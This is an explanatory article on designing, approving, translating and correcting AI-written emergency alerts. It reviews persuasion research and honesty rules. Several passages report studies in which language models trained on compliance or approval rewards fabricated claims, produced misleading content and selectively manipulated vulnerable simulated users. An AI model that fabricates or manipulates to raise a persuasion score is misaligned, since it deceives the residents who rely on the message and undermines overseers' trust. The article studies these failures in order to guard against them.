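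OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Its 2025 versions say that, by default, models should not mislead users by making false statements or withholding information that would change a user's understanding. Models also should not use psychological manipulation or selective emphasis to steer users towards an agenda of their own. OpenAI also commits to not letting anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation.

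That last commitment is the most relevant to emergency alerts because most of the other rules protect the user. When a county uses a model to write an alert, the county is the user, and the residents who receive the alert never interact with the model. The agenda is also the county's, not the model's. It is unclear from OpenAI's commitment whether a true but selective statistic counts as manipulation if it gets people away from a flood. A county that wants to protect residents from such messages has to prohibit them in its own message policy and state whether it makes any exception for saving lives.

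## Letting a system learn which messages work

An agency that has ruled out dishonest messages still has to choose among honest ones, and it may want software to learn from residents' responses which wording works best. The response the agency chooses to reward affects what the software learns.

### A/B tests and bandits

In an A/B test, the agency sends each of two messages to a random half of recipients and compares the results. If about half of people comply, reliably detecting a difference as small as two percentage points takes roughly 10,000 people per message, and more in practice because neighbours copy one another. An agency can't send neighbours different wireless emergency alerts, so it would have to compare whole districts or use an app that many residents don't have.

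A *bandit algorithm* sends the message that is doing better so far to more people. Suppose a county app sends messages A and B to 20 people each, and 12 people who got A and 9 who got B tap "I am leaving". A common method called Thompson sampling starts by treating every response rate as equally likely. After these results, its estimates are 59% for A (13 ÷ 22) and 45% for B (10 ÷ 22), both very uncertain. For each new recipient, it draws a plausible rate at random for each message and sends the message with the higher draw. About 82 of the next 100 people would get A.

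Suppose 41 of those 82 people tap, as do 12 of the 18 who get B. The estimates become 52% for A and 55% for B, and A's share of new recipients falls to about 37%, so the algorithm no longer favours a message whose earlier lead may have been only luck.

*Contextual* bandits also use facts about the recipient. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) describes one that chooses among four types of exercise message based partly on how confident each person feels.

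Bandit algorithms don't suit evacuations well. On the departure curve used earlier (s = 2 hours), only about 3% of the households that will eventually leave have gone after half an hour. An algorithm that adjusted to those early departures would favour the messages that work on the quickest people, who need the least help. Taps arrive sooner, but people who tap may not leave. The algorithm also collects little data on a message once it stops sending it. *Algorithms for Adaptive Experiments that Trade-off Statistical Analysis with Reward* (2021) addresses this by assigning some people purely at random.

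### What a compliance reward teaches

A bandit algorithm chooses among existing messages. Developers can also train a language model to write new ones by scoring its drafts and adjusting the model to make drafts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose an accurate draft gets 60% of people to leave, one that adds heavy pressure gets 63%, and one that falsely reports deaths in the next street gets 66%. If the score is the compliance rate, training favours the false report even if nobody asked for a lie, because the score doesn't depend on whether the message is true.

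In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Another model played a juror and reported how likely it was to convict. The reward was almost entirely the rise in that probability. When the juror started at 10%, training increased the average rise from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smallest model. Fabricated claims went from about one per case to more than six, although nobody had told the models to lie. Logical arguments also made the juror more likely to convict, but the reward didn't distinguish them from fabrications.

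Some of the fabrication was probably not deliberate, since the models also became worse at detecting fabricated claims during training. But in an emergency, a fabricated claim that a road is open is just as dangerous when the model can't detect the fabrication.

Telling a model to be truthful may not keep it truthful when it is trained to persuade. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, while instructing the models to stay truthful. Misleading or harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons. The increases were often small in absolute terms, such as from 0.9% to 1.4% of one model's sales pitches.

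*DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to an evacuation. Its system talks to a resident threatened by a wildfire and chooses a persuasion strategy at each turn, such as an empathetic or a directive one. In training, a conversation scored 1 if the resident agreed to evacuate and 0 otherwise. When paid participants played the residents, the system persuaded them in 44 of 54 conversations and a language model with no special training persuaded them in 42 of 54, so the training made no clear difference.

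One of the residents, Ross, was a van driver stranded with elderly passengers who needed another vehicle sent. Human operators in an earlier study had persuaded him in 27 of 29 conversations, but the AI operators did so in only 9 of 18. Zhang and colleagues found that the AI often sounded plausible without making a workable commitment. Rewarding the system for agreement makes this worse, because it gets the full score for promising a van whether or not one exists.

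Compliance is also the wrong measure when the instruction is mistaken. If more persuasive wording gets another 100 people to take a route that leads into the fire, the system records a success, and it counts the residents who saw smoke ahead and turned back as failures. Over time, it could learn to discourage the checking that saved them. After Los Angeles County's mistaken countywide evacuation warning in January 2025, such a system would have scored best if every resident had left.

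### Evidence from politics and charity

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of AI persuasion. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale. On average, the persuasive conditions shifted opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. Conversations with two of the models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

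| What changed | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | +2.3 points |
| Choosing each reply with a second model that predicts belief change (open models) | +2.3 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 points |
| Personalising to the individual | +0.4 points |

Models persuaded people mainly by making more factual claims, and their claims tended to become less accurate as they made more of them. Across all conversations, 81% of claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the prompt asked for facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other prompts. In the most persuasive combinations of methods, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

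However, the false claims may not have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. If this holds for emergencies, an agency that required its messages to be true would lose little persuasiveness.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI shifted political attitudes 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters. After coaching, the debaters were as persuasive as an AI limited to their speed and to about 55 words a message, instead of its usual 294. A 360-character American phone alert holds about 60 words, which leaves little room for the AI's main advantage of writing longer messages, but a chatbot linked from the alert would have plenty of room.

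In that study, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied. An agency therefore can't rely on residents' complaints to reveal that a system has started making false claims.

Changing people's opinions is different from getting them to act. In the second of two experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the methods that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best methods for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures (+16.2 points), while helping people plan how they would act produced more signatures (+21.2 points). A system that learns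 from what residents say they believe could therefore choose the wrong message. The result also gives some support to honest, practical wording such as "Decide now who will collect the children."

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) looked for manipulation in conversations between Google's Gemini 3 Pro and people in Britain, the United States and India. The study counted eight kinds of manipulative cue, including appeals to guilt and false urgency. In the public policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one cue when it was instructed to use them. When it was given only a goal and told not to deceive, 8.8% did. Using more cues didn't reliably make the model more persuasive, and people who received appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their minds. That is only a correlation, since the model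 may have appealed to fear when people were already resisting.

None of these effect sizes should be used in an evacuation forecast. The participants had agreed to take part, mostly for pay, and the actions took a few minutes or cost a few pounds. Akbulut and colleagues also found that results for finance, health and public policy did not predict one another, and that results in India differed from those in the other two countries.

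The warning about rewards probably carries over better. Fabrication increased in the trial experiment because the reward didn't depend on truth, and a reward for evacuating wouldn't either. People facing an approaching fire also have less time to check a claim than people discussing tax policy.

### Other things to reward

An agency could reward the system for *correct understanding*, measured by asking recipients what the message told them to do, where and by when. This is quick to measure and favours clear writing. But people may correctly understand an order that sends them down the wrong road, or one they can't follow because they have no car.

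The system's reward could be based on *accurate risk belief*, measured by comparing the danger people think they face with the forecast. This can also reward lying, because if residents discount official figures, the system scores best by exaggerating them. The measure also depends on the forecast being right, and many people find it hard to state a belief as a probability.

A third option is *action that people endorse afterwards*. *RLHS* (2025) argues that rating chatbots on the spot gives them an incentive to manipulate what users expect to happen, and proposes asking for the rating after the user, or a simulated user, has learned the outcome. For evacuations, this would penalise a message that frightened people into a pointless journey. But it would also penalise a sound order to evacuate when the risk of a flood was low, because usually no flood would follow. People who died can't give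 a rating, so the survivors' answers would make staying look safer than it was. Agencies could reduce the effect of luck by asking, "Given what we knew then, was this the right advice?", though hindsight would still influence the answers.

The last option is *compliance subject to a fixed honesty constraint*. Wei and colleagues tried something similar by subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each dishonest or coercive strategy that a checking model found. For the smallest model, this cut such strategies by 57%, or by 72% if the model first trained on honest examples from a stronger model. But the juror's shift in belief grew by roughly 30% over training, compared with about 75% when belief was the only goal. Without a penalty, the effects of instructions and honest examples faded as training continued. Models that learned to detect fabrications almost perfectly still used dishonest or coercive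 strategies nearly as often as before.

A penalty like this reduces the reward for dishonesty but doesn't rule it out. A lie that raises the juror's belief by 0.4 still gains 0.1 after the penalty. A fixed constraint would discard any draft that failed the check, however many people it might persuade. But the system will learn to exploit whatever the checker misses, especially statements that are true but selective. The constraint also wouldn't stop a message that honestly describes a mistaken order.

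Developers can train a model to write warnings without rewarding it for persuasion. *CrisiText* (Gonella, Campedelli et al., 2025) used a language model to write more than 100,000 warnings that followed expert guidelines, as training material for other models. Two experts reviewed 1,000 of them and found wrong advice in five. That error rate is too high to send warnings unchecked, and no residents saw the messages, but the method does not reward exaggeration.

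Sometimes an agency can measure the outcome it wants directly. *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system that decides when to issue heat alerts and is rewarded for reducing heat-related hospital admissions. The system has a limited number of alerts and accounts for how the frequency of past alerts affects the public's response. Heatwaves happen often enough for a system to learn this way, but a town may see only one dangerous wildfire in a generation.

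For evacuation orders, the safest choice is to let the system learn which of several approved messages people understand best. Officials can then use compliance data to find where people need help, without rewarding the system for compliance.

### Personalising the message

A system can often use the same personal information to give people facts they need or to learn how to pressure them.

| What the system knows | A use that informs | A use that exploits |
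|---|---|---|
| Language | Sends the full order in Vietnamese | Poses as a member of the Vietnamese community |
| Disability | Says which buses have wheelchair lifts | Plays on a fear of being left behind |
| Location | Gives the expected depth on that street | Names the street to suggest a danger it doesn't face |
| Fears | Tells someone worried about her dog that the shelter takes pets | Picks whichever threat frightens her most |
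| Politics | Almost none | Tells people that their opponents want them to stay |
| Past behaviour | Tells someone who stayed last time that this flood will be higher | Uses guilt because guilt worked on him before |

In the informing column, the personal detail changes which facts are useful to the recipient, while in the exploiting column it changes only how the system pressures or misleads them.

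Some cases are disputed, such as sending Republicans a message from a Republican sheriff and Democrats one from a Democratic mayor. Supporters could say that each group hears a true warning from someone it trusts. But the agency would need to keep records of people's political views or guess them, and residents who found out that they were targeted by party might trust neither official again. Sending everyone a joint message from both officials avoids these problems.

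Using past behaviour to choose messages is also difficult. Telling a man that this flood will be higher than the one he stayed for is useful, but he may reasonably object to the county keeping a record that he stayed. The agency could instead tell everyone on his street that this flood will be higher than the earlier one.

Cultural tailoring is another borderline case. *Tailoring Generative AI Chatbots for Multiethnic Communities in Disaster Preparedness Communication* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested hurricane chatbots on 441 Black, Hispanic and white residents of Florida. People found the chatbots more credible when they used a formal tone or fitted the user's cultural background, and credibility was associated with stronger intentions to seek and share information. Familiar examples can make advice easier to use. But the paper also suggests that people may subconsciously respond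 to a tailored chatbot as a member of their own group, even though it isn't one. A chatbot that says it is software and offers locally relevant advice keeps most of the benefit without gaining trust through a false impression of shared identity.

Agencies would probably lose little by refusing to exploit people's fears or politics, since personalisation added less than half a point in the large political study. The risk of allowing it is greater. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were gullible enough to reward harmful advice, a chatbot learned to recognise them and gave that advice only to them. Using AI judges to filter the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. An auditor who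 sampled 100 conversations at random would see about two with vulnerable users, so audits need to test separately how the system treats them.

Residents also compare messages while deciding what to do. If one household's alert stresses drowning and a neighbor's stresses road closures, both households may suspect a scam. Everyone should therefore get the same core instruction, with personal details below it.

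### Testing messages on people in danger

Researchers normally ask people for consent before experimenting on them, but an agency can't do that while a river is rising. It also can't let people withdraw from a message they have already read. If the share of people who leave is 5 percentage points lower with one version than with the other, and 20,000 people receive the worse version, a thousand people stay who might have left. A bandit algorithm would reduce that number, but only if it learned which version was better before the flood arrived.

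On the other hand, an agency that sends everyone one untested wording also risks their lives. If the wording is confusing, like the ammonia alert full of abbreviations, the whole town gets the worse version and nobody learns from it. It seems inconsistent to require consent for comparing two reasonable messages but not for sending either one to everyone.

This argument makes a convincing case for testing, but most testing can happen before the emergency. Agencies can ask residents to read draft alerts and explain what they would do, and can compare wordings in announced drills. They can also use low-risk notices, such as those for planned road closures, to learn which layouts people understand. None of these methods reproduces fear or the hardship of leaving home, so they are more useful for finding confusing messages than for predicting compliance.

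Testing on simulated residents is cheaper still, but it can make the worse system look better. When language models played the residents in the wildfire experiment, the adaptive system persuaded 17 of 27, while the untrained model persuaded 22 of 27. With human role-players, the adaptive system did slightly better than the untrained model. Zhang and colleagues then made the simulated residents more demanding, and the adaptive system did better there too, but the researchers needed the human results to know what to fix.

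Deception in experiments also needs care. Akbulut and colleagues judged that causing real harm would be indefensible, so they used invented investment funds and food supplements and told participants the truth afterwards. A fake evacuation order would be much harder to justify, because people might crash while evacuating and might doubt the next order.

A randomised comparison of two messages during a real emergency is defensible only if both are accurate and contain everything people need to act, and officials have no good reason to think one is worse. An independent ethics board should approve the comparison in advance, and the agency should tell residents before the season that it may vary its wording and let app users opt out. Someone must also have the authority to stop the test and send everyone the better message. A test of whether a false or more frightening message saves more lives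 would fail these conditions, even if most residents had agreed to take part.

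## Writing, approving and correcting the message

The honesty constraint has to cover the whole set of messages a county sends, because a reviewer who checks them one at a time can approve every one and still let the county deceive its residents. In a large emergency, the county sends different instructions to different zones, updates them through the night and translates them, and an AI system can produce a version for every street.

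### Honesty rules for a whole population

For a set of messages, the constraint comes to four rules:

- No message contains a false statement.
- No message uses a true statement chosen to mislead.
- No message expresses more confidence than the evidence supports.
- No message contradicts what another group's message states or implies.

Suppose a wildfire threatens two adjoining zones, North and South, that share one road out. Forecasters give the fire a 60% chance of reaching North tonight and a 50% chance of reaching South about an hour later. The road can't carry both zones at once, so officials want North to leave first. They tell North, "The fire is moving toward your zone. Leave now." They tell South, "The fire is moving toward the North zone. Your zone is not under an evacuation order."

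Every sentence is true, but people in South will reasonably conclude that they are fairly safe, though they face almost the same risk as North and are waiting only because of the road. A family that needs an hour to get a grandmother into the car would want to know that. A reviewer who sees only South's message cannot spot the problem. A reviewer who sees both can find it by asking what each group would believe about the fire and comparing the answers with the forecast.

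An honest pair of messages would open with the same facts: "The fire could reach North by 8 p.m. and South by 9 p.m. The road cannot carry everyone at once." North residents would then be told to leave now, and South residents to pack, leave at 6:30 and call a given number if they need help or more time. Some people in South will leave early anyway. Planners must allow for their cars and must not hide the risk to keep them off the road.

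Messages can also mislead as a group. Suppose a county writes "likely" in 50 alerts over several years, and the predicted event follows only 15 of them. Nobody can show that any one alert was false, since likely events often don't happen, but together the alerts overstated the danger. An agency can prevent this by defining "likely" as, say, a 60% chance or more and comparing its alerts with the outcomes.

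The simplest way to enforce the rules is to draw every message from one record that gives each fact's source, time and probability. Versions can then differ in action, route, language and detail, but not in the facts about the hazard. The agency can post all the versions on one public page, where residents and reporters can compare them.

No alert has room for every relevant fact, so the second rule treats an omission as misleading if the missing fact would change what a reasonable recipient does. Officials can still withhold some facts. For example, while police search a building for a gunman, an alert may leave out where the officers are, but it must not say that the gunman has left.

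### Rewriting the ammonia alert

Snair and colleagues print a sample ammonia alert from a fictional Riverside County. It contains most of the facts a resident needs, but in a form that few residents could use.

| Element | In the original | In the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Source | "RCEMA" | The county's name |
| Hazard | A "LVL 3 HAZMAT INCIDENT" and a chemical formula | What is leaking and what it can do to people |
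| Place | A railway milepost, two numbered sectors and two highways | The highways |
| Time | When the county sent it, and "immediately" | When the county sent it, "NOW", and when to expect an update |
| Action | "SIP protocols", and an order not to evacuate | Go indoors, close up the house and don't leave |
| Reason | None | Someone who leaves could drive into the gas |

Put together, the new alert has 353 characters:

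> Riverside County, 8:15 AM: A derailed train is leaking ammonia, a gas that can burn your lungs and kill. If you are north of Highway 54 and west of I-49, or close by, go indoors NOW. Close windows and doors. Turn off fans and AC. Do not leave. You could drive into the gas. We don't know how long this will last. Update by 8:45 AM on local TV and radio.

The rewrite keeps the uncertainty that affects what people should do. "Or close by" replaces the original's "generally" because the edge of the danger area is only approximate. Going indoors disrupts people little, so a vague edge does little harm here, but an evacuation order would need a precise one. "Can burn" and "could drive into" don't imply that the gas has reached every street. The alert also says that nobody knows how long the leak will last.

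The rewrite leaves out the size of the leak, the wind, and how well a particular house keeps gas out. Residents couldn't do much with those facts in the first minute, but the broadcast update should include them. As in the original, the two highways mark only the southern and eastern edges of the zone, so a real writer would have to look up the other two edges and name a town or road. The rewrite adds a promise of an 8:45 update, which the county has to keep even if it has nothing new to report.

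Older phones need a version of at most 90 characters: "Toxic gas leak in this area. Go indoors NOW. Shut windows. Do not leave. Riverside County". This version has no room for the reason or any uncertainty, so the fuller version should follow on every other channel.

Nobody should have to write such a message from scratch at 8:15 in the morning. *The Warning Lexicon*, the bank of standard phrases, covers 48 hazards and includes 112 instructions. A language model can combine these phrases with the details of the event in seconds, though its advice depends on what it is given.

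Gonella and colleagues built CrisiText, a collection of model-written warnings. They used GPT-4o-mini to turn archived American alerts and descriptions of terrorist attacks into sequences of events and write a warning of up to 300 characters for each event. They trained a small model on this data and tested it on kinds of emergency left out of its training. An AI judge preferred the version trained and prompted with official safety instructions in 74% of comparisons for attacks, 71% for winter weather and 63% for tornadoes.

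A drafting tool should therefore be given the official advice for the hazard, especially if the hazard is rare. In a separate test, models that were also given earlier messages from the same emergency wrote drafts slightly closer to the reference messages. Including those messages should also help drafts follow the rule against contradictions. But Gonella and colleagues did little analysis of factual accuracy, and they want such tools to assist experts rather than replace them.

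### Stating uncertainty and drawbacks

Officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce public trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this question with 5,780 people. In the first, people read an estimate, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain, alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". Trust in the number averaged 4.52 on a seven-point scale for the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague statement.

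When four of the experiments were pooled, the range reduced trust in the number slightly and had almost no effect on trust in the source. It had no detectable effect on either kind of trust among 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't reduce trust, but people also didn't notice the uncertainty. "4 to 7 feet of water on River Street" is therefore probably better wording for an alert than "an estimated 5 feet" or "5 feet, possibly more".

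Being open about drawbacks involves a difficult trade-off. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, ran experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Telling people about a vaccine's negative features made them less willing to take it but raised their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't increase acceptance, and it lowered trust and made people more willing to endorse conspiracy theories.

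The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports more encouraging results from a British trial in April 2021. Readers found a balanced message about COVID vaccines no less trustworthy than a persuasive one, and those who were neutral or negative about the vaccine found the balanced message slightly more trustworthy.

None of these people had to act within minutes. The uncertainty experiments concerned past or present facts, such as unemployment, that nobody had to act on. Someone deciding on a vaccine can read more and decide next week. Greater trust next year also doesn't help a man who stays because the alert mentioned a drawback and then drowns.

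Hiding the drawbacks of an evacuation is risky for the people who go. A family that doesn't know the drive will take four hours may set out without water, fuel or medicine. The best compromise is to pair each serious drawback with what to do about it: "The drive may take 4 hours. Bring water and medicine." The alert should include any uncertainty that would change what people should do, and the rest can go on a web page.

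### What to say about AI, the forecast and staying behind

The main reason to disclose that AI wrote an alert is that people may trust the agency less if they find out later. In the experiment by Long and colleagues, a label shown with a message significantly reduced the message's credibility and how much people learned from it, but preserved the agency's credibility. Late discovery substantially damaged trust in the agency. But a label uses scarce characters, gives people one more thing to check, and doesn't help them decide what to do. It could also obscure the fact that the county is responsible for the alert, regardless of who or what wrote it.

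If an official approved the alert, the county can reasonably sign it in its own name without mentioning AI, as long as it announced its use of AI before the season and repeats this on the page where it posts its alerts. That isn't concealment, although some residents will never see the announcement. If software sent the alert without approval, the text should include the words "Automatic alert". This label takes 15 characters and lets people know that nobody has checked the alert, which helps them decide how far to trust it.

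Publishing a compliance forecast during the emergency is harder to defend, because the forecast can change what people do. Reading that "40% of your district will stay" may keep people at home or stigmatise the district. Publishing would be more open, and volunteers could use the numbers, but officials should give the forecast only to responders at first and publish it after the emergency, alongside what residents did. In the meantime, they should tell residents about the decisions they based on it, such as where extra buses will stop. If a reporter asks for the number, officials can decline to give it, but they can't claim that they expect everyone to leave.

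Advice for people who stay might sound like permission to stay, but leaving it out gives no help to those who can't go. The first order should focus on leaving and give a number to call for transport. A later message can tell those still in the zone where the safest place is and how to report that they are there. As long as leaving is still safer, that message should say so plainly. Once the water is over the road, the instruction has to change: "It is now too late to leave safely. Go to the highest floor and take your phone." Officials who keep repeating "Leave now" after that point to seem consistent are giving dangerous advice.

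### Two minutes of human approval

Reading a 360-character alert takes about 20 seconds. An officer who has two minutes to review one should spend most of that time checking what can't be learned from the text.

| Question | How the officer can answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the danger real? | Ask a source that the AI system didn't use, such as the fire commander |
| Will it reach the right people? | Compare the outline on the map with the places in the text |
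| Is it the right action? | Decide between leaving and staying indoors before reading the draft |
| Can people do it? | Confirm that the named road or shelter is open |
| Does it match the other messages? | Read the neighbouring zone's alert beside it |

The officer can leave grammar and style until after checking where the alert will go. When Los Angeles County mistakenly sent an evacuation warning to nearly ten million people, checking the map would have helped more than proofreading. If the officer can't confirm a detail within two minutes, it is usually better to cut it than to delay the alert.

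Approval can easily become a formality. At the CrisiText error rate of 5 in 1,000, a county that sent ten alerts a year would see one wrong draft in about 20 years, and by then its officers would have come to expect every draft to be correct. Accepting a machine's output with too little scrutiny is called *automation bias*. Jitkajornwanich and Kee (2025), in *Smart Alerts for Complex Risks*, add that a system's thresholds and confidence scores can shape officials' judgement even when they believe they are deciding independently.

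A mistake can also gain authority as people pass it on, because each person who receives it may assume that someone earlier checked it. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report made with the help of AI circulated across the US military. It claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning a response, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

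An agency can measure whether its approval works by planting errors in drills:

share of wrong alerts sent = share of drafts that are wrong × share of errors the officer misses

If 0.5% of drafts are wrong and officers catch 12 of 20 errors planted in drills, they miss 40%, and about one alert in 500 will still go out wrong. The agency should also record how long each approval takes, because repeated four-second approvals suggest that officers aren't checking the drafts carefully. Drills are better evidence than a run of drafts approved unchanged, since those drafts may just have been good.

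Jitkajornwanich and Kee describe three ways to divide the work. AI can advise while people write, AI can write while people approve, or both can analyse the situation separately and combine their results. The third takes the most staff but gives the approving officer an assessment that the software hasn't influenced, so it suits large evacuations best. In all three, the officer needs the power to stop the alert, because otherwise signing it only lets the county blame them for a decision they couldn't change.

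### When software may send an alert alone

Issuing a message automatically is defensible when waiting for a person would use up most of the warning time, the action is quick and easy to reverse, and people approved the wording in advance. Earthquake alerts meet these conditions. An evacuation with three hours' notice doesn't, because a two-minute check uses only about 1% of the time and a mistake could put thousands of cars on the road. The ammonia leak is an intermediate case. If gas sensors beside the track had detected it, it would have been reasonable to tell people automatically to go indoors and have a person check the instruction while they closed their windows.

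The system also needs inputs that a prankster can't fake and software can't misread. Diaz (2026) reports in *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers* that hoaxers are using synthetic voices and sound effects to make convincing fake emergency calls. Leh (2026) reports in *Waco police warn residents about AI-generated crime alerts* that an AI-generated alert in Waco, Texas, described a training exercise as the shooting of an officer. Calls and overheard reports should therefore never trigger a public instruction by themselves, however many there are, since one person with a voice generator can make fifty calls. Requiring agreement between two kinds of evidence, such as a sensor and a camera, would stop most of these errors, though it would also delay some real alerts.

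### Translation errors

Translation is one of the strongest reasons to use AI in warnings. GAO's *Weather Safety* (2026) found that state and local governments sent most of their phone alerts only in English from December 2019 to December 2024, although about 26 million people in the United States have limited English. More than 30 National Weather Service offices now use automatic translation, and the National Hurricane Center has issued AI-translated Spanish advisories since the 2025 season, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau.

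But a fluent translation can hide a dangerous mistake. In *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging*, Ayvazyan, Hao and Pym (2026) had ChatGPT translate Australian earthquake instructions and asked translation students what they would do. The English told people not to use a doorway unless it was strong and close by. The Spanish used the word for "door", and only 44% of readers understood that the instruction was about sheltering under the frame. When the students revised the translation with the English beside it, only 13% corrected that word. In Chinese, nearly half the responses to the translation of "drop to the ground" included lying face down, which Ayvazyan and colleagues consider dangerous.

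The researchers deliberately filled the text with doubtful passages, so these figures don't show how often AI translations usually go wrong. The translations also date from October 2024, and by April 2025 ChatGPT no longer made the door error, even without special instructions. The reviewers' failure is more worrying, because better software won't fix it. A reviewer should first read the translation without the English and say what it tells people to do, since someone who has read the original already knows what it is supposed to mean.

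Messages in less common languages need more care. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested translation of COVID-19 texts in 30 languages and found that translations from English were consistently worse than translations into English. The systems were therefore better at translating what affected people wrote than at translating instructions for them. Language models also rated the urgency of the same scenario differently depending on its language, sometimes from "Not Urgent" to "Critical", while human raters agreed. The study tested mostly small open models, and the best current ones may do much better, but an agency should still ask a speaker of the language whether a translation sounds urgent enough.

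A model can instead write each warning directly in the reader's language. For *CrisiLangs* (Gonella, Menini and Guerini, 2026), native speakers translated 1,000 CrisiText warnings into Italian, German, Greek and Bulgarian. A model trained on these translations wrote warnings closer to the human versions than a model without that training did. Separately written warnings may read more naturally, but their facts can differ, which would break the rule against contradictions. It is safer for most agencies to translate standard messages before the season, have native speakers check them, and fill in only places and times on the day. According to GAO, American mobile networks will have to support templates in English and 14 other languages from 2028.

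### Forged alerts

People can also fake official messages. Help Net Security's *Phishing can masquerade as emergency alerts for disasters, researchers warn* describes a laboratory test in which ordinary phones displayed forged alerts as genuine because the broadcast system can't verify who sent a message. The test didn't show that anyone has done this to the public. Forging a document doesn't require radio equipment, and Bureau of AI's *Fake AI-generated advisory impersonating Mississippi Gov. Tate Reeves spread on social media* (2026) describes a forged advisory that used state seals and a made-up signature to announce restrictions on outdoor gatherings.

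An agency can't prevent every forged alert, but it can make forgeries easier to recognise by listing every live alert on one official page, using the same web address every time, and telling residents in advance that it will never request money or a password in an alert. When a fake appears, the agency should say exactly which claim is false and what the current instruction is. A forged all-clear is the most dangerous kind because people already want to follow it.

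### Corrections and all-clear messages

The correction should go to the same phones through the same channel as the mistaken alert. The agency can draft it before sending the original, so that nobody has to write it in a panic. Hawaii took 38 minutes to correct its false missile alert. A usable correction says what was wrong, what is true and what people should do now: "Riverside County: Our 8:15 AM alert went to the whole county by mistake. If you are south of Highway 54, you do not need to stay indoors. We are sorry." The agency can explain the cause once it knows it. If AI was involved, the explanation should say so, without using the software as an excuse.

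People also need to know when the danger is over, but American agencies rarely send a phone alert to tell them. When they do, they often say only that the earlier alert has expired. *Are we safe yet?* (2025) reports an online experiment in which 815 residents of Portland, Oregon, imagined an earthquake, a bomb threat or a wildfire. After the first alert, some were told that the alert had ended, some were told that the danger had passed and what they could now do, and some got no follow-up.

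Either follow-up made the messages easier to understand and act on, reduced fear and anger, and made the agency seem more credible and open. For many of these outcomes, the message about the danger did significantly better than the one about the alert, and most participants preferred it. Nobody was in real danger, so the experiment can't show whether people would go home sooner or more safely.

For the ammonia leak, "The 8:15 AM alert has expired" would leave people wondering whether the gas had gone. A better message is "Riverside County, 10:40 AM: The ammonia leak has stopped and crews have measured safe air across the area. You can go outside. Open your windows." The county may say this only if crews took the measurements. If they checked only the main streets, the county has to say so, because the rule about confidence also applies to good news.

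### Scoring the response afterwards

A review should score the forecast, the reach of the message, the delay and the truthfulness separately, for example after a county orders 1,000 households to leave and 610 do.

| Score | What the reviewers compare | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | The share who left and the range forecast beforehand | 61%, inside the range of 58% to 82% |
| Reach | Households that got the order in time and all households in the zone | 740 of 1,000 |
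| Delay | The time from first evidence to order, and from order to departure | 25 minutes, then a median of 2.1 hours |
| Truthfulness | Each factual claim and what officials knew when they sent it | 11 of 12 claims supported |

The overall compliance rate was 61%, but if nobody left without receiving the order, 82% of the households that received it left, so the county should work on reach before changing the wording. The unsupported claim in the message was that a road was open, when police had closed it 40 minutes earlier. A single score combining compliance and accuracy could have hidden that error because turnout was good.

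Someone who didn't send the message should score its truthfulness, preferably before learning how many people evacuated. They should judge it by what officials knew at the time, so a stated 40% chance of flooding isn't wrong just because the river didn't flood. A claim that officials had no evidence for fails even if it later turned out to be true and everyone who believed it survived.
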